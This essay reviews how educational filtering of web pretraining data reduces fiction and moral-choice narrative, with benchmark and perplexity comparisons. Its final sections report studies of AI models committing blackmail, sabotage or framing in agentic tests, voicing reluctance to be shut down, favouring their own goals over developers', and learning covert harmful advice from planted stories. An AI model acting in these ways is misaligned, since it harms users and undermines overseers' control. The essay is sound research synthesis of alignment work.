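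The sign is more likely to be negative. The annotation prompt rewards explanation, and a blog post that explains dementia has less room for a quarrel over the care home. But a positive sign is also plausible. The weakest blog posts are probably link lists and product plugs that describe nobody's inner life. If the classifier mainly removes those, the surviving blogs could be more reflective than the average blog. Interiority per token would then rise within the format, even as most personal writing disappeared.

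### What counts as a moral choice

None of the 12 features records a moral choice. Cognition covers motives, and conflict includes a struggle with oneself, but neither depends on whether a person had alternatives or whether one of them would have wronged somebody. The event features also leave out some choices, because Johnson and colleagues exclude events that didn't happen. If a woman decides not to report her friend to the police, her silence adds nothing to event density. The emotion score is also higher when a text describes a character's feelings directly than when it shows only behaviour. A husband who reads his wife's letters and grows colder towards her could therefore score lower than a diarist who writes that he is jealous.

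Two of the sample passages show how little narrative quality can have to do with moral choice. Johnson and colleagues reduced ten of the features to three summary axes and printed an extreme passage from each end. The passage at the top of one axis, in which somebody walks to the post office on a windy autumn day as leaves swirl, reads like a story but contains no decision. The passage at the bottom is almost entirely about decisions. In it, a Reddit user explains that healing from a violent childhood meant forgiving the person responsible and giving up the mother they had longed for.

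Labeling the moral of each story instead would be difficult. Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025), in *NarraBench*, list both "motivation" and "moral" among the aspects of narrative that a model should understand. They class the moral as something to judge from the whole text, with room for different answers, so three-sentence passages would not be enough. Readers from different cultures may draw different lessons from the same story (*Lessons Without Borders?*, 2026). Stories also often leave the lesson unstated, and Guan, Liu and Huang (2022), in *A Corpus for Understanding and Generating Moral Stories*, treat inferring the moral from the plot as one of the hard parts of understanding them.

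A definition by parts avoids most of this, because people who disagree about the lesson can still agree about what happened. A text tells of a moral choice if it has:

- an agent, meaning a particular person or character who acts or holds back;
- options, at least one of which would harm someone or break a duty;
- a reason for the choice, whether the text states it or clearly implies it;
- a consequence for somebody.

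*Moral Stories* (2020) is a precedent. It is a dataset of short stories that people wrote to a fixed plan, in which an actor wants something and can get it by following or breaking a social norm. Each action has its own consequence. For example, if the norm is about tipping, the actor might want to pay for a meal.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a much stricter test. A model extracted dilemmas from four classic books and wrote each one in formal logic as a situation and two duties. A solver then checked that the situation allows either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The same model wrote both the dilemma and its logical form, so passing doesn't show that the book contains the conflict.

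The strict test would also exclude many ordinary moral choices. A diner can both pay the bill and leave a tip, so skipping the tip is a temptation rather than a dilemma. Most of the choices people are held responsible for are like this, and a count for training text should include them.

| Text | Agent | Options | Reason | Consequence | Moral choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
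| Court report of an assault | yes | implied | partly | yes | borderline |
| Ethics textbook on a runaway trolley | no | yes | yes | imagined | no |

**The fable** easily meets the definition. The boy can keep watch or raise a false alarm, he lies because he is bored, and nobody comes to help when the wolf appears. The fable would meet the definition even without its closing moral, whereas the annotation prompt seems to favour stories that spell out their lesson.

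NarraDolma includes a news report from Norwich about a woman whom a court found guilty of punching another woman. A doorman had heard her demanding to know who had her handbag. The report has an agent, a victim, a verdict and something like a motive, but no sign of her deciding. A strict labeller would say that it describes only an act, while a lenient one would count it as a choice because anyone who throws a punch could have chosen not to. The lenient reading would let in nearly every crime story on the web, so it seems better to require that the text show the alternative, if only by mentioning a warning that the person ignored.

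An ethics textbook is hard to classify because it may discuss morality on every page without describing anyone's actual choice. In one standard example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless "you" divert it towards one. The options and reasons are clearer than in most novels, but the case is hypothetical and no particular person makes the choice. The same textbook might go on to describe an engineer who reported a fault and lost her job, and that page would count as an account of moral choice. An educational filter would probably keep both pages, so filtering could increase the share of moral theory in a corpus while removing accounts of people deciding what to do.

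### What researchers have counted instead

Research on moral content in text has mostly measured things other than agents, motives and moral choice. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) has 16,123 Reddit comments that trained annotators labelled for sentiments such as care, loyalty and purity. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) presents a classifier for similar categories and applies it to Reddit and Twitter. Running such a classifier over FineWeb-Edu would take fairly little compute, but it would detect moral language rather than moral choice. It would probably flag a comment that calls a senator a disgusting traitor, though the comment describes no choice, and it may miss a chapter in which a clerk quietly puts a letter back in the drawer.

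*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) comes closer to pretraining data. Its case study searched the open training data of OLMo-2 for phrases matching the model's answers to moral questions. For answers in English, over 90% of the matching documents came from a filtered web crawl. The crawl makes up so much of the corpus that it would supply many matches by size alone, so this share doesn't show that it is especially rich in moral reasoning. Only about 3% of the tokens in the answers overlapped word for word with the matches, and a document can share a phrase with an answer without being a story about a choice.

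The most useful model for a count comes from work on harmful text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rescore the FineWeb sample that Hugging Face had used to train the educational classifier, rating each text from 0 to 5 for safety with a short justification. Because the scale measures harm, it can't separate a thoughtful novel about a murder from a lurid one by how well each depicts a decision. But the work shows that labeling those pages a second time is practical, and they already have educational scores.

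### The missing measurement

A direct count could use that sample with a different prompt. A researcher would run the educational classifier over the pages and sort them by rounded score into three bands (0 or 1, 2, and 3 or more). They would then draw about 10,000 random pages from each band and have a large model answer four questions about each page, one for each part of the definition. If 5% of the pages in a band described a moral choice, a sample of that size would estimate the figure to within about 0.4 percentage points, not counting labelling errors.

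The labels should cover whole pages, or at least several thousand words at a time. Three sentences can show fear or anger, but the reason for a choice and its consequence may be chapters apart.

People would need to check the labels in every band, because small error rates do a lot of damage when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose 5% of pages really qualify, and the model catches 90% of them but also wrongly accepts 5% of the others. It would report 9.25%, nearly twice the truth. A standard correction recovers the right answer:

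true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (hit rate − false-positive rate)

With these figures, (9.25% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) gives 5%. The correction works only if the error rates are right for the band being measured, and they may well differ between bands. A model could wrongly label a lesson about a general's strategy as a moral choice, which would raise the estimate for the highest band, and miss an unspoken motive in fan fiction, which would lower the estimate for the lowest. Having three people label a few hundred pages in each band would reveal such a pattern and show whether people can agree on the four parts, which nobody has tested.

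Weighting the bands by their token counts would then give the amplification factor and survival rate of moral-choice narrative at thresholds of 2 and 3. Running NarraBERT and the WebOrganizer format classifier on the same pages would supply both sums in the formula for focalization and for conflict. Recording where on the page the choice occurs would also be useful. If most choices come after the first 512 tokens, the classifier never processed them, and which stories survive depends on their openings.

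## What models trained on the filtered text do worse and better

Models trained on FineWeb-Edu do clearly better on science and school-subject questions than models trained on FineWeb. They are clearly worse at predicting informal writing, and possibly a little worse on questions about social situations. Whether they also write worse stories is unknown, because the published comparisons don't test story writing.

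### Predicting books, Reddit and the web

Penedo and colleagues trained two models of the same size, 1.71 billion parameters, one on FineWeb and the other on FineWeb-Edu. They then measured each model's perplexity on Paloma, a collection of texts for testing how well a model fits different kinds of writing. Perplexity depends on the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens that actually come next:

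perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. A model that always guessed among 22 equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 22.

| Text | FineWeb model | FineWeb-Edu model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 | 8% worse |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 | 25% worse |
| Web pages from C4 | 12.7 | 15.6 | 23% worse |
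| Wikipedia | 8.7 | 8.6 | 2% better |
| Scientific preprints | 32.3 | 23.4 | 28% better |

Much of the loss on Reddit may come from slang, spelling and abbreviations, which a model can predict badly while still being able to follow a quarrel. On tweets in African American English, perplexity more than doubled, from 247 to 575. Tweets rarely have room for a story, so these features probably explain most of that rise, and Reddit has plenty of them too. Some of the Reddit loss may still reflect a weaker grasp of people and their motives, because Johnson and colleagues found that Reddit passages score high on focalization and conflict.

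The Wikipedia articles in Paloma allow a cleaner comparison because their style varies little by subject. The FineWeb-Edu model's perplexity was 39% higher than the FineWeb model's on articles about the arts and entertainment and 30% higher on sports and recreation, but 15% lower on periods of history. Articles about films have no more dialogue than articles about history, so the difference must come mainly from the subject. This fits the earlier evidence that the classifier selects partly by subject. However, the FineWeb-Edu model did 7% better on the performing arts, so the pattern isn't a simple bias against culture.

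### Why books suffer least

Paloma's book texts come from RedPajama, an open attempt to recreate the training data of Meta's Llama models, and they mix fiction with nonfiction. The 8% loss on books is therefore a poor measure of the loss on fiction. Compared with the FineWeb model, the FineWeb-Edu model probably predicts a popular history of the Tudors better and a romance novel worse, so the two effects would partly cancel.

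Perplexity averages logarithms, so it is easy to work out how much the mixture could hide. Suppose half the tokens are fiction:

ln(24.0 / 22.1) ≈ ½ × (log change on nonfiction) + ½ × (log change on fiction)

Penedo and colleagues don't report perplexity on fiction and nonfiction separately, so any estimate for fiction depends on an assumption about nonfiction. If perplexity on nonfiction didn't change, perplexity on fiction rose by about 18%. If perplexity on nonfiction fell by 10%, perplexity on fiction rose by about 31%, a larger increase than on Reddit.

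However, the filter probably affected books as a whole less than Reddit. Publishers edit books, and their sentences resemble the professional prose that the filter scores highly. Most modern books were also never in FineWeb, so the filter had few to remove.

Overlap between the training and test texts may also have helped. Penedo and colleagues deliberately left it in to see how well each dataset covers each kind of writing. If each model was trained on 350 billion tokens, as in Hugging Face's larger comparisons, one used about 2% of FineWeb and the other about 27% of FineWeb-Edu. A page that passed the filter was therefore over ten times as likely to be in the FineWeb-Edu model's training text as in the FineWeb model's. An old novel that passed because of its scholarly introduction could have improved the FineWeb-Edu model's score on books, even though most other novels were removed.

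### Better at exams, slightly worse at everyday situations

Models trained on the filtered text do much better on knowledge tests. In Penedo and colleagues' comparison, training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC from 46% to 57%. MMLU has four-choice questions in 57 subjects, and guessing gets 25%, so the score rose from 8 points above guessing to 12. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, whereas the model trained on Matrix, the next best dataset on this test, needed about 300 billion.

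ARC consists of science exam questions for pupils in roughly grades 3 to 9, which is close to the level named in the annotation prompt. The biggest gain therefore came on the test that best matches the filter's definition of quality. The gain is real, but it isn't evidence of a general improvement of the same size.

Wettig and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the same set of tests, which also covers everyday common sense. They trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens, using text from their unfiltered corpus for one and the top 15% by educational score for the other. Each test question came with five worked examples.

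| Test | What it asks | Unfiltered | FineWeb-Edu | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | easier school science questions | 62.2 | 71.9 | +9.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science questions | 34.0 | 42.3 | +8.3 |
| OpenBookQA | science facts combined with common sense | 44.0 | 48.2 | +4.2 |
| MMLU | academic and professional subjects | 30.3 | 34.3 | +4.0 |
| WinoGrande | which of two people or things a word refers to | 56.1 | 57.7 | +1.6 |
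| CommonsenseQA | general knowledge of everyday life | 59.0 | 60.0 | +1.0 |
| PIQA | how to do a physical task | 71.3 | 69.9 | −1.4 |
| HellaSwag | the likeliest continuation of a short description | 57.5 | 56.0 | −1.5 |
| Social IQa | what people feel, want or do next | 49.9 | 47.9 | −2.0 |

Social IQa is the closest of these benchmarks to the subject matter of fiction. A typical question might describe someone who lends a neighbour a drill and never gets it back, then ask how the lender feels, with three answers to choose from. The score fell, plausibly because the filter removes most text about family and friends.

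Models trained on the filtered text probably score lower on HellaSwag because the filter removed advice on tasks such as icing cakes and sanding floors, more than because it removed stories. The test's short descriptions of what happens next resemble narrative, but the mixture of web text that Wettig and colleagues calculated would suit it best contained far more tutorials, with extra pages on homes, hobbies, fashion and beauty.

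By contrast, the WinoGrande score rose, even though the benchmark tests pronoun resolution, which readers of fiction do constantly. A question might state that Anna thanked Maria because she had helped with the move, and ask who had helped.

Most of the overall gain comes from the filtered text's mix of topics and formats. Wettig and colleagues found that random pages mixed in the same proportions kept up to 84% of it. The exam gains seem to come mainly from having more science and history. The models also fit ordinary web text poorly, and the study's perplexity figures suggest this is mostly because of which pages the filter picks within each topic and format.

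### How far to trust a two-point drop

A difference of two points on one test can easily be luck. If a model gets about half of n questions right, the standard error of its score is:

standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

Penedo and colleagues cut their longer tests to 1,000 questions. At that size, the standard error of one model's score is 1.6 points, and the standard error of the difference between two models is about 2.2 points, or somewhat less because both answer the same questions. Sampling error could easily explain the 2.0-point drop on Social IQa, but the 9.7-point rise on ARC-Easy is far too large for that.

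Training adds its own noise, because two models trained on different random samples of one dataset score differently. Emami Gohari and colleagues measured this by training three models of 1.4 billion parameters on each dataset, with 350 billion tokens each. They averaged the scores over 11 tests, some of them given in two versions:

| Training text | Average score | Standard deviation over three runs |
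|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 56.3 | 0.14 |
| Threshold of 2 | 57.4 | 0.19 |
| Threshold of 3 | 58.4 | 0.14 |

The average gain from filtering is therefore well supported, and at a threshold of 2 it was still 0.9 points for 7-billion-parameter models. Individual tests are noisier than an average over many. Emami Gohari and colleagues also chose these 11 tests for their stability, and put Social IQa instead in a longer list of tests that are less reliable for small models.

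Wettig and colleagues' results are another reason to be cautious about blaming educational filtering for lower Social IQa scores. They compared nine ways of choosing training text, and the scores ranged only from 47.4 to 50.7. Reweighting the unfiltered corpus by topic alone gave 47.8, slightly below FineWeb-Edu, so the score can fall by two points without educational filtering. The small loss on HellaSwag, by contrast, is probably genuine, because FineWeb-Edu came last of the nine and Penedo and colleagues saw the same decline at stricter thresholds.

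A test made of stories, such as LAMBADA, would be more informative. LAMBADA's narrative passages are missing their last word, and were chosen so that people can guess it after reading the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. For example, if a woman hides a letter in a piano in the opening lines and later opens the lid and takes something out, a model has to connect the two events to work out that the missing word is "letter".

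Emami Gohari and colleagues included LAMBADA but published only an average for its group, language understanding, which also includes HellaSwag and WinoGrande. With a threshold of 2, this average fell from 47.6 to 47.2, while world knowledge rose from 39.0 to 42.2. The LAMBADA score may have fallen further if the other tests in the group improved, or it may not have fallen at all. Still, the figures suggest that the looser threshold does little damage to this kind of reading, and they come from three runs instead of one.

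### Training on one kind of text at a time

When a filter removes stories along with much other text, it is hard to tell what the stories contributed. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) instead trained each model on a single register, the linguistic term for a kind of text such as recipes, news reports or discussion forums. They copied Penedo and colleagues' set-up, training models with 1.71 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, so that the results would be comparable.

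| Training text | Average over nine tests |
|---|---|
| FineWeb | 46.6% |
| All registers, in their natural proportions | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to and instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Informational description | 43.7% |
| News alone | 41.8% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

The model trained on narrative text did well on Social IQa and WinoGrande but barely beat guessing on ARC-Challenge. The model trained on informational description, which includes wikis, led on MMLU and both ARC tests but was mediocre or poor on most of the other tests. This is roughly the trade-off one would expect from an educational filter, though the WinoGrande result doesn't match Wettig and colleagues' figures.

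The social benefit is modest. Myntti and colleagues plot the results for individual tests instead of tabulating them, but they report that Social IQa scores hardly moved during training. The largest rise was about 3 points, for the Narrative model and for one trained on pages that both instruct and inform, so text with no obvious stories helped about as much as narrative text. A 2-point loss under FineWeb-Edu would be substantial compared with that rise, if it were real.

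The bigger problem is that the study has no separate class for fiction, so it can't show what novels or fan fiction teach a model. Its "Narrative" class holds about 545 billion tokens, of which 404 billion, nearly three quarters, are news. Most of the rest is blogs.

These experiments give some indirect support to the value of personal narrative. Models trained on news alone scored an average of 2.4 points lower than models trained on the whole Narrative class. News makes up about three quarters of that class, so the rest seems to add a lot. But models trained on a mixture of registers usually beat those trained on a single register, so variety may explain part of the difference.

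The good results for Opinion may matter more. This class covers reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, and the model trained on it excelled at Social IQa, WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA. People who write reviews and opinion posts explain what they wanted and why someone's behavior annoyed them, usually without much plot. The educational filter removed nearly all user reviews from the WebOrganizer corpus. If models learn social knowledge largely from such writing, keeping novels in the training data would restore only part of what the filter removes.

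Myntti and colleagues also tested a mixture of instructions, descriptions and opinion, which averaged 47.5%, higher than FineWeb. Adding Narrative as a fifth part lowered the average to 47.2% and noticeably reduced the MMLU score. The total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so the narrative displaced other text, and the result doesn't show that adding stories without removing anything else would make a model worse. All of these results come from single runs, and a difference of 0.3 points is too small to support a conclusion.

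### Nobody asked the models for a story

The lyrics model came last on average, and Myntti and colleagues point out that none of the nine tests measures anything a model might learn from poems. The same is true of fiction. Each test gives the model a question or a short text and has it choose an answer. Even Social IQa's texts are only a sentence or two long, too short for characters or events to develop. A model could therefore lose the ability to sustain a plot and still get the same scores.

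Penedo and colleagues chose such tests because they needed small models to score above chance, improve steadily during training and give similar results in repeated runs. Judging the quality of short stories written by models this small would meet none of these criteria. The team acknowledges that it used only academic benchmarks and that tests closer to how people use language models might be more reliable.

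For *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) used a language model to sort 573,453 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with free chatbots that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The model classed 195,271 of them, or 34%, as requests for fiction. In a sample of 300 that the researchers labelled by hand, 97% of the conversations the model marked as fiction really were.

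About 2% of the people who asked for fiction account for more than 80% of the conversations behind the 34% figure, and some requested versions of one story for months. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell to 7.1%. Their definition of fiction also includes role-play and "what if" questions about television characters. WildChat's users weren't typical, since the service required no account and may have attracted people who wanted explicit material, which makes up 27% of the fiction.

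Still, 7% is a large share for an ability that none of the nine tests covers. About half of the fiction conversations involved fan fiction, which would probably score 0 under the annotation prompt. Developers who choose a filter by these benchmarks are therefore discarding examples of something their users ask for, and the benchmarks don't measure how much this weakens a model's fiction writing.

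A useful test of story-writing would have to resemble what people request. Gupta and colleagues found that users write long, specific prompts and revise them repeatedly, whereas researchers often test models with a single generic line. They also argue that predictability isn't always a fault, because many users want a familiar kind of story again with small changes.

### Post-training as a rival explanation

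If a chatbot writes dull fiction, the cause may be post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for this. It uses four versions of OLMo 32B: the base model and the versions produced by each of three post-training steps, which trained the model first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally on tasks with checkable solutions.

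The team cut human stories off at 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of their length and had each version write the rest. Most of the stories, 3,023 of them, came from *The New Yorker*. One of the measures is how unevenly a story moves between topics. The researchers turned each sentence into a vector, measured the distance from each sentence to the next, and calculated the coefficient of variation:

CV = standard deviation of the distances / average distance

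A story that spends five sentences on a kitchen table and then jumps ten years gets a high value, while one that moves forward by the same amount of time in every sentence gets a low value. Each sentence was also classified by emotion, and writing styles were compared across stories.

| *New Yorker* stories | Human ending | Base model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic (CV) | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
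| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variety of style (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human writers, and post-training cut it to well under half the human level. A shortage of conflict in the pretraining text can't easily explain this drop. Li and colleagues suspect that the web has, if anything, too much emotionally charged writing. They found similar drops in conflict and surprise between the base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They also cite work by Sil Hamilton and David Mimno, who traced the recurring names and settings in machine-written stories to preference data rather than pretraining corpora.

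Li and colleagues dispute the idea that post-training only tones down an overwrought draft, as an editor would. They point out that the finished model's writing went past the human level and became too muted, and that the *New Yorker* stories, which differ most from it, were professionally edited.

The base model continued raw text, while the later versions received an instruction in a chat format, so differences between the base model and the first later version could come from the prompt as well as the training. Nobody had readers judge whether the flatter stories were worse.

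More importantly for FineWeb-Edu, all four versions of the model share the same pretraining, so the experiment can't show how a different pretraining corpus would have changed the results. The final model's topics moved 22% more evenly than the human authors' did, but the base model's already moved 8% more evenly, so post-training explains only part of the gap. Filtering and post-training could both contribute, since filtering could narrow the range of stories a model is trained on and post-training could narrow the range it writes.

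The effects of filtering and post-training could be separated with fairly little work. Hugging Face has released the models from its comparisons, including those trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, and none of these has had post-training. Researchers could give both kinds of model the same story openings and apply Li and colleagues' measures to the results. This would show whether the filter alone flattens fiction, at least in models this small.

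Post-training also seems to weaken popular fiction less than literary fiction. The share of sentences with conflict or surprise fell 21 points below the human level for *New Yorker* stories, but only about 6 points below it for stories from StoryStar, a free self-publishing site. Li and colleagues didn't test fan fiction, which makes up half of WildChat's fiction requests. If it behaves like the StoryStar stories, post-training would weaken it relatively little, and a shortage of fan fiction in the pretraining text could then matter more.

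## Whether fewer stories change how a model behaves

Nobody seems to have compared the behavior of two models that differ only in how much ordinary human narrative they were trained on. The nearest experiments suggest that stories, sometimes in small amounts, can change how a model behaves. But researchers used machine-written stories made for the experiments and mostly added them late in training, so the results may not hold when a filter removes novels and blogs from trillions of tokens.

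The worry about filtering rests on an argument with four steps:

1. A language model learns patterns of conduct from the people and other agents in its training text.
2. Stories show motives and choices more fully than explanatory text does.
3. Educational filtering removes stories.
4. A model trained on the filtered text therefore has fewer examples, or different ones, to draw on when it acts.

The removal of stories is the best supported of these, but a model trained on a fixed number of tokens loses far less fiction than the filter discards.

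### Do models pick up conduct from characters?

The main theory for why fewer stories would change a model's behaviour comes from *The Persona Selection Model*. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. They list real humans and fictional characters among the sources for these characters. On this theory, a corpus with fewer stories gives post-training fewer or different characters to work with. How many are enough is a separate question, and even a few billion tokens of fiction contain a great many characters.

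*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests the idea directly. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further training on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking becomes insulting, and the adviser starts to slip in harmful suggestions while staying friendly. In ordinary chats on other topics, the trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of the chats where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude chats. All the characters in the stories were human, and the model continued to identify itself as an AI.

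A second experiment used stories that never state the motive. The adviser helps cheerfully with spreadsheets, but the narration mentions fingers pausing over the keyboard. After training on 4,000 of these stories, another model, Kimi-K2.6, chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories whose narration implied that the adviser liked spreadsheets. So a model can learn a motive that the text only hints at. Much fiction conveys motives this way, and the annotation prompt doesn't award points for it.

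Some characters influenced the model more than others. When helpful and dismissive advisers had different verbal quirks, the model adopted the helpful adviser's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive one's in about 10%. Characters whose mugs and sweatshirts linked them to elite universities also influenced it more. If pretraining works the same way, losing many fan fiction villains might affect a model less than losing a few patient, well-informed people. FineWeb-Edu's shift from amateur to professional writing might then do less damage than we would expect from the token counts, though this is speculation.

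These stories average 500 to 1,000 words and have hardly any plot. In one set of experiments, on a model without post-training, the effect also became substantially weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text resembling a pretraining corpus, and ordinary fiction is always mixed with such text.

There is a little evidence from real pretraining text, though only from one example. *Story Imprinting* cites 2023 work in which Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated which documents had most influenced particular answers. In one answer, an AI assistant said that it didn't want to be shut down, and one of the most influential documents was about a human struggling to survive in the desert.

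### What stories add to explanation

Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, come closest to training matched models with and without novels. They trained two copies of BERT, an early Google model that fills in hidden words, on 2 billion words each. One copy was trained only on Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels.

On unseen novels, the copy trained partly on fiction correctly guessed 66% of hidden words, against 54% for the Wikipedia copy. On unseen Wikipedia articles it did slightly worse overall (63% against 65%), but it was better at guessing "she", "them", "know", "want" and "would". Roland and So also looked for the fiction passages where training on novels had improved prediction most, one from each of 50 authors. Every passage had more than one character. In a typical one, a woman in a hospital bed sees a man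 clench his jaw and realises that he wants to argue.

So models seem to learn something about wanting and intending from novels that they learn less well from an encyclopedia. This finding is about language rather than behavior, since BERT can't give advice or carry out a task. FineWeb-Edu is also far more varied than Wikipedia, the encyclopedia in the comparison.

Better evidence that motives affect conduct comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a model working as an agent could reach its goal by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant passing up similar opportunities reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's thinking about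 its values, the rate fell to about 3%, which suggests that the reasons mattered more than the good behaviour.

However, the reasons also worked outside a story. The rate fell to about 1% after training on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which users describe their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gives careful advice. Matching that result with examples modelled on the test took about 85 million tokens. The advice is closer to a good essay on ethics than to a novel, and text of that kind has a fair chance of passing an educational filter.

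*Consistency Is Not Validity* also reports a discouraging result for literature. It compares training a small Gemma model on moral dilemmas from classic books with training it on invented ones. The dilemmas from books reliably changed only how direct the model's answers were, and didn't make its moral judgement more valid. But the model was rewarded for the quality of its arguments about the extracted dilemmas, not trained to predict the text of the books, so the result has limited bearing on pretraining.

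### Pretraining on more text about AI

The most relevant pretraining experiment is in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether text about badly behaved AI makes models behave badly. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, an open web corpus, and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a final stage with longer and better documents. They did not use FineWeb-Edu, and DCLM's own filter tends to raise the share of creative writing.

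The team tested the models on 4,174 questions. Each puts an AI in a difficult position and offers two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action, the one that goes against what its developers intend.

| Training text | Questions covered by the added documents | Other questions |
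|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A change to about 1% of the text therefore had a very large effect. Creative Writing makes up a similar share of a filtered web corpus, so stories could be common enough to matter. But the added documents were far more focused on one subject than fiction is. For each question in the first column, the team generated an average of 2,815 documents on good behaviour, all about an AI in a similar situation.

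These documents took forms that were mostly not stories, such as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters, but they also included science fiction passages and film plots. The main results don't separate the forms. The content is closer to narrative than the forms suggest, since each document describes an AI that takes one action and explains why it rejected the other.

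Tice and colleagues tried stories alone in midtraining, using two sets. One had 5,219 pieces of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast machine companion. The other had 28,872 new stories about a virtuous entity with a made-up symbol for a name. Both did much worse than the targeted documents, although the new stories helped somewhat when the prompt identified the model as that entity.

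The team suggests that stories use many of their tokens on scenery and plot, and that models this small may not carry lessons from low-stakes scenes over to high-stakes ones. The targeted documents also resembled the test, which may explain most of the result. The experiment compares two ways of writing about good AI and didn't vary the amount of fiction about people.

### Stories that did help

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with fiction. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that acts in line with Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave), and then on general chats. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less in the blackmail and sabotage tests than one trained without the stories, even though none of the stories targeted those situations.

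The best-known result from this work is a fall in blackmail from 65% to 19%, but this can't be attributed to the stories alone, because the training text was a large mixture of stories and other documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts. A separate comparison better isolates the stories' effect. Adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to the other documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. For example, a rate of 30% without the stories would fall to between 10% and 23% with them.

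Part of that gain may come simply from having more text, because blackmail also fell as the team enlarged the whole collection. Adding 30 million tokens of non-fiction instead would show how large that part is.

The team added stories because narration can show a character's reasons and inner state as well as the action. In many of the 12,000 stories, an AI handles criticism calmly or sets a sensible limit during an ordinary difficult conversation. The team isn't sure this psychological detail was necessary, and thinks any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

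It is unclear why stories worked for Anthropic and mostly failed for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic used larger models and trained on the stories in a separate step, whereas Tice and colleagues mixed theirs into 50 billion tokens of other text, where they made up 1–2%. The AI in Tice and colleagues' stories was also often a minor character. Dilution is the most relevant difference for FineWeb-Edu, and it makes a large effect from ordinary fiction less likely.

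Both teams wrote about AI characters, while nearly all the fiction that the filter removes is about people. This difference may matter less than it seems, because in preliminary trials for *Story Imprinting*, stories about AIs didn't influence the model significantly more than stories about humans did.

### The case that the loss is harmless or helpful

A lot of fiction is about cruelty, revenge and manipulation, and a lot of science fiction is about machines that turn on their makers. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude most likely learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. If so, a filter that discards such stories may do some good. The drop from 45% to 31% when Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI also suggests that such a filter could help.

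In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for web pages that might contribute to a model's misaligned personas. They first found patterns of internal activity that grow stronger when a model is trained on subtly harmful advice. Boosting one of these patterns made a Gemma model give misaligned answers 62% of the time. They then searched a million web pages for those that activated the patterns most. Many of the top pages were about villains, domination and manipulation, and they came mainly from opinionated blogs and fan sites describing fictional characters. FineWeb-Edu probably excludes most pages like these.

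Removing stories about villains may do little to change a model's behavior. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on lightly cleaned, human-written pages about villains, at most 4.6% of a model's answers were misaligned, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on the same pages produced 10.4% misaligned answers and far fewer incoherent ones. Human writing about villains seems fairly harmless in this form, though the team lacked the resources to test it in pretraining, where the patterns would have formed.

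The filter is also a clumsy way to remove bad examples, since it is probably as likely to discard a gentle story about a robot nurse as a violent one about a robot army. A clear newspaper article on why AI might escape human control could well pass. FineWeb-Edu may therefore have a higher ratio of warnings about AI to stories about AI than the web does. Tice and colleagues used a list of terms that removed both articles and fiction, so their result can't show which of the two caused the harm.

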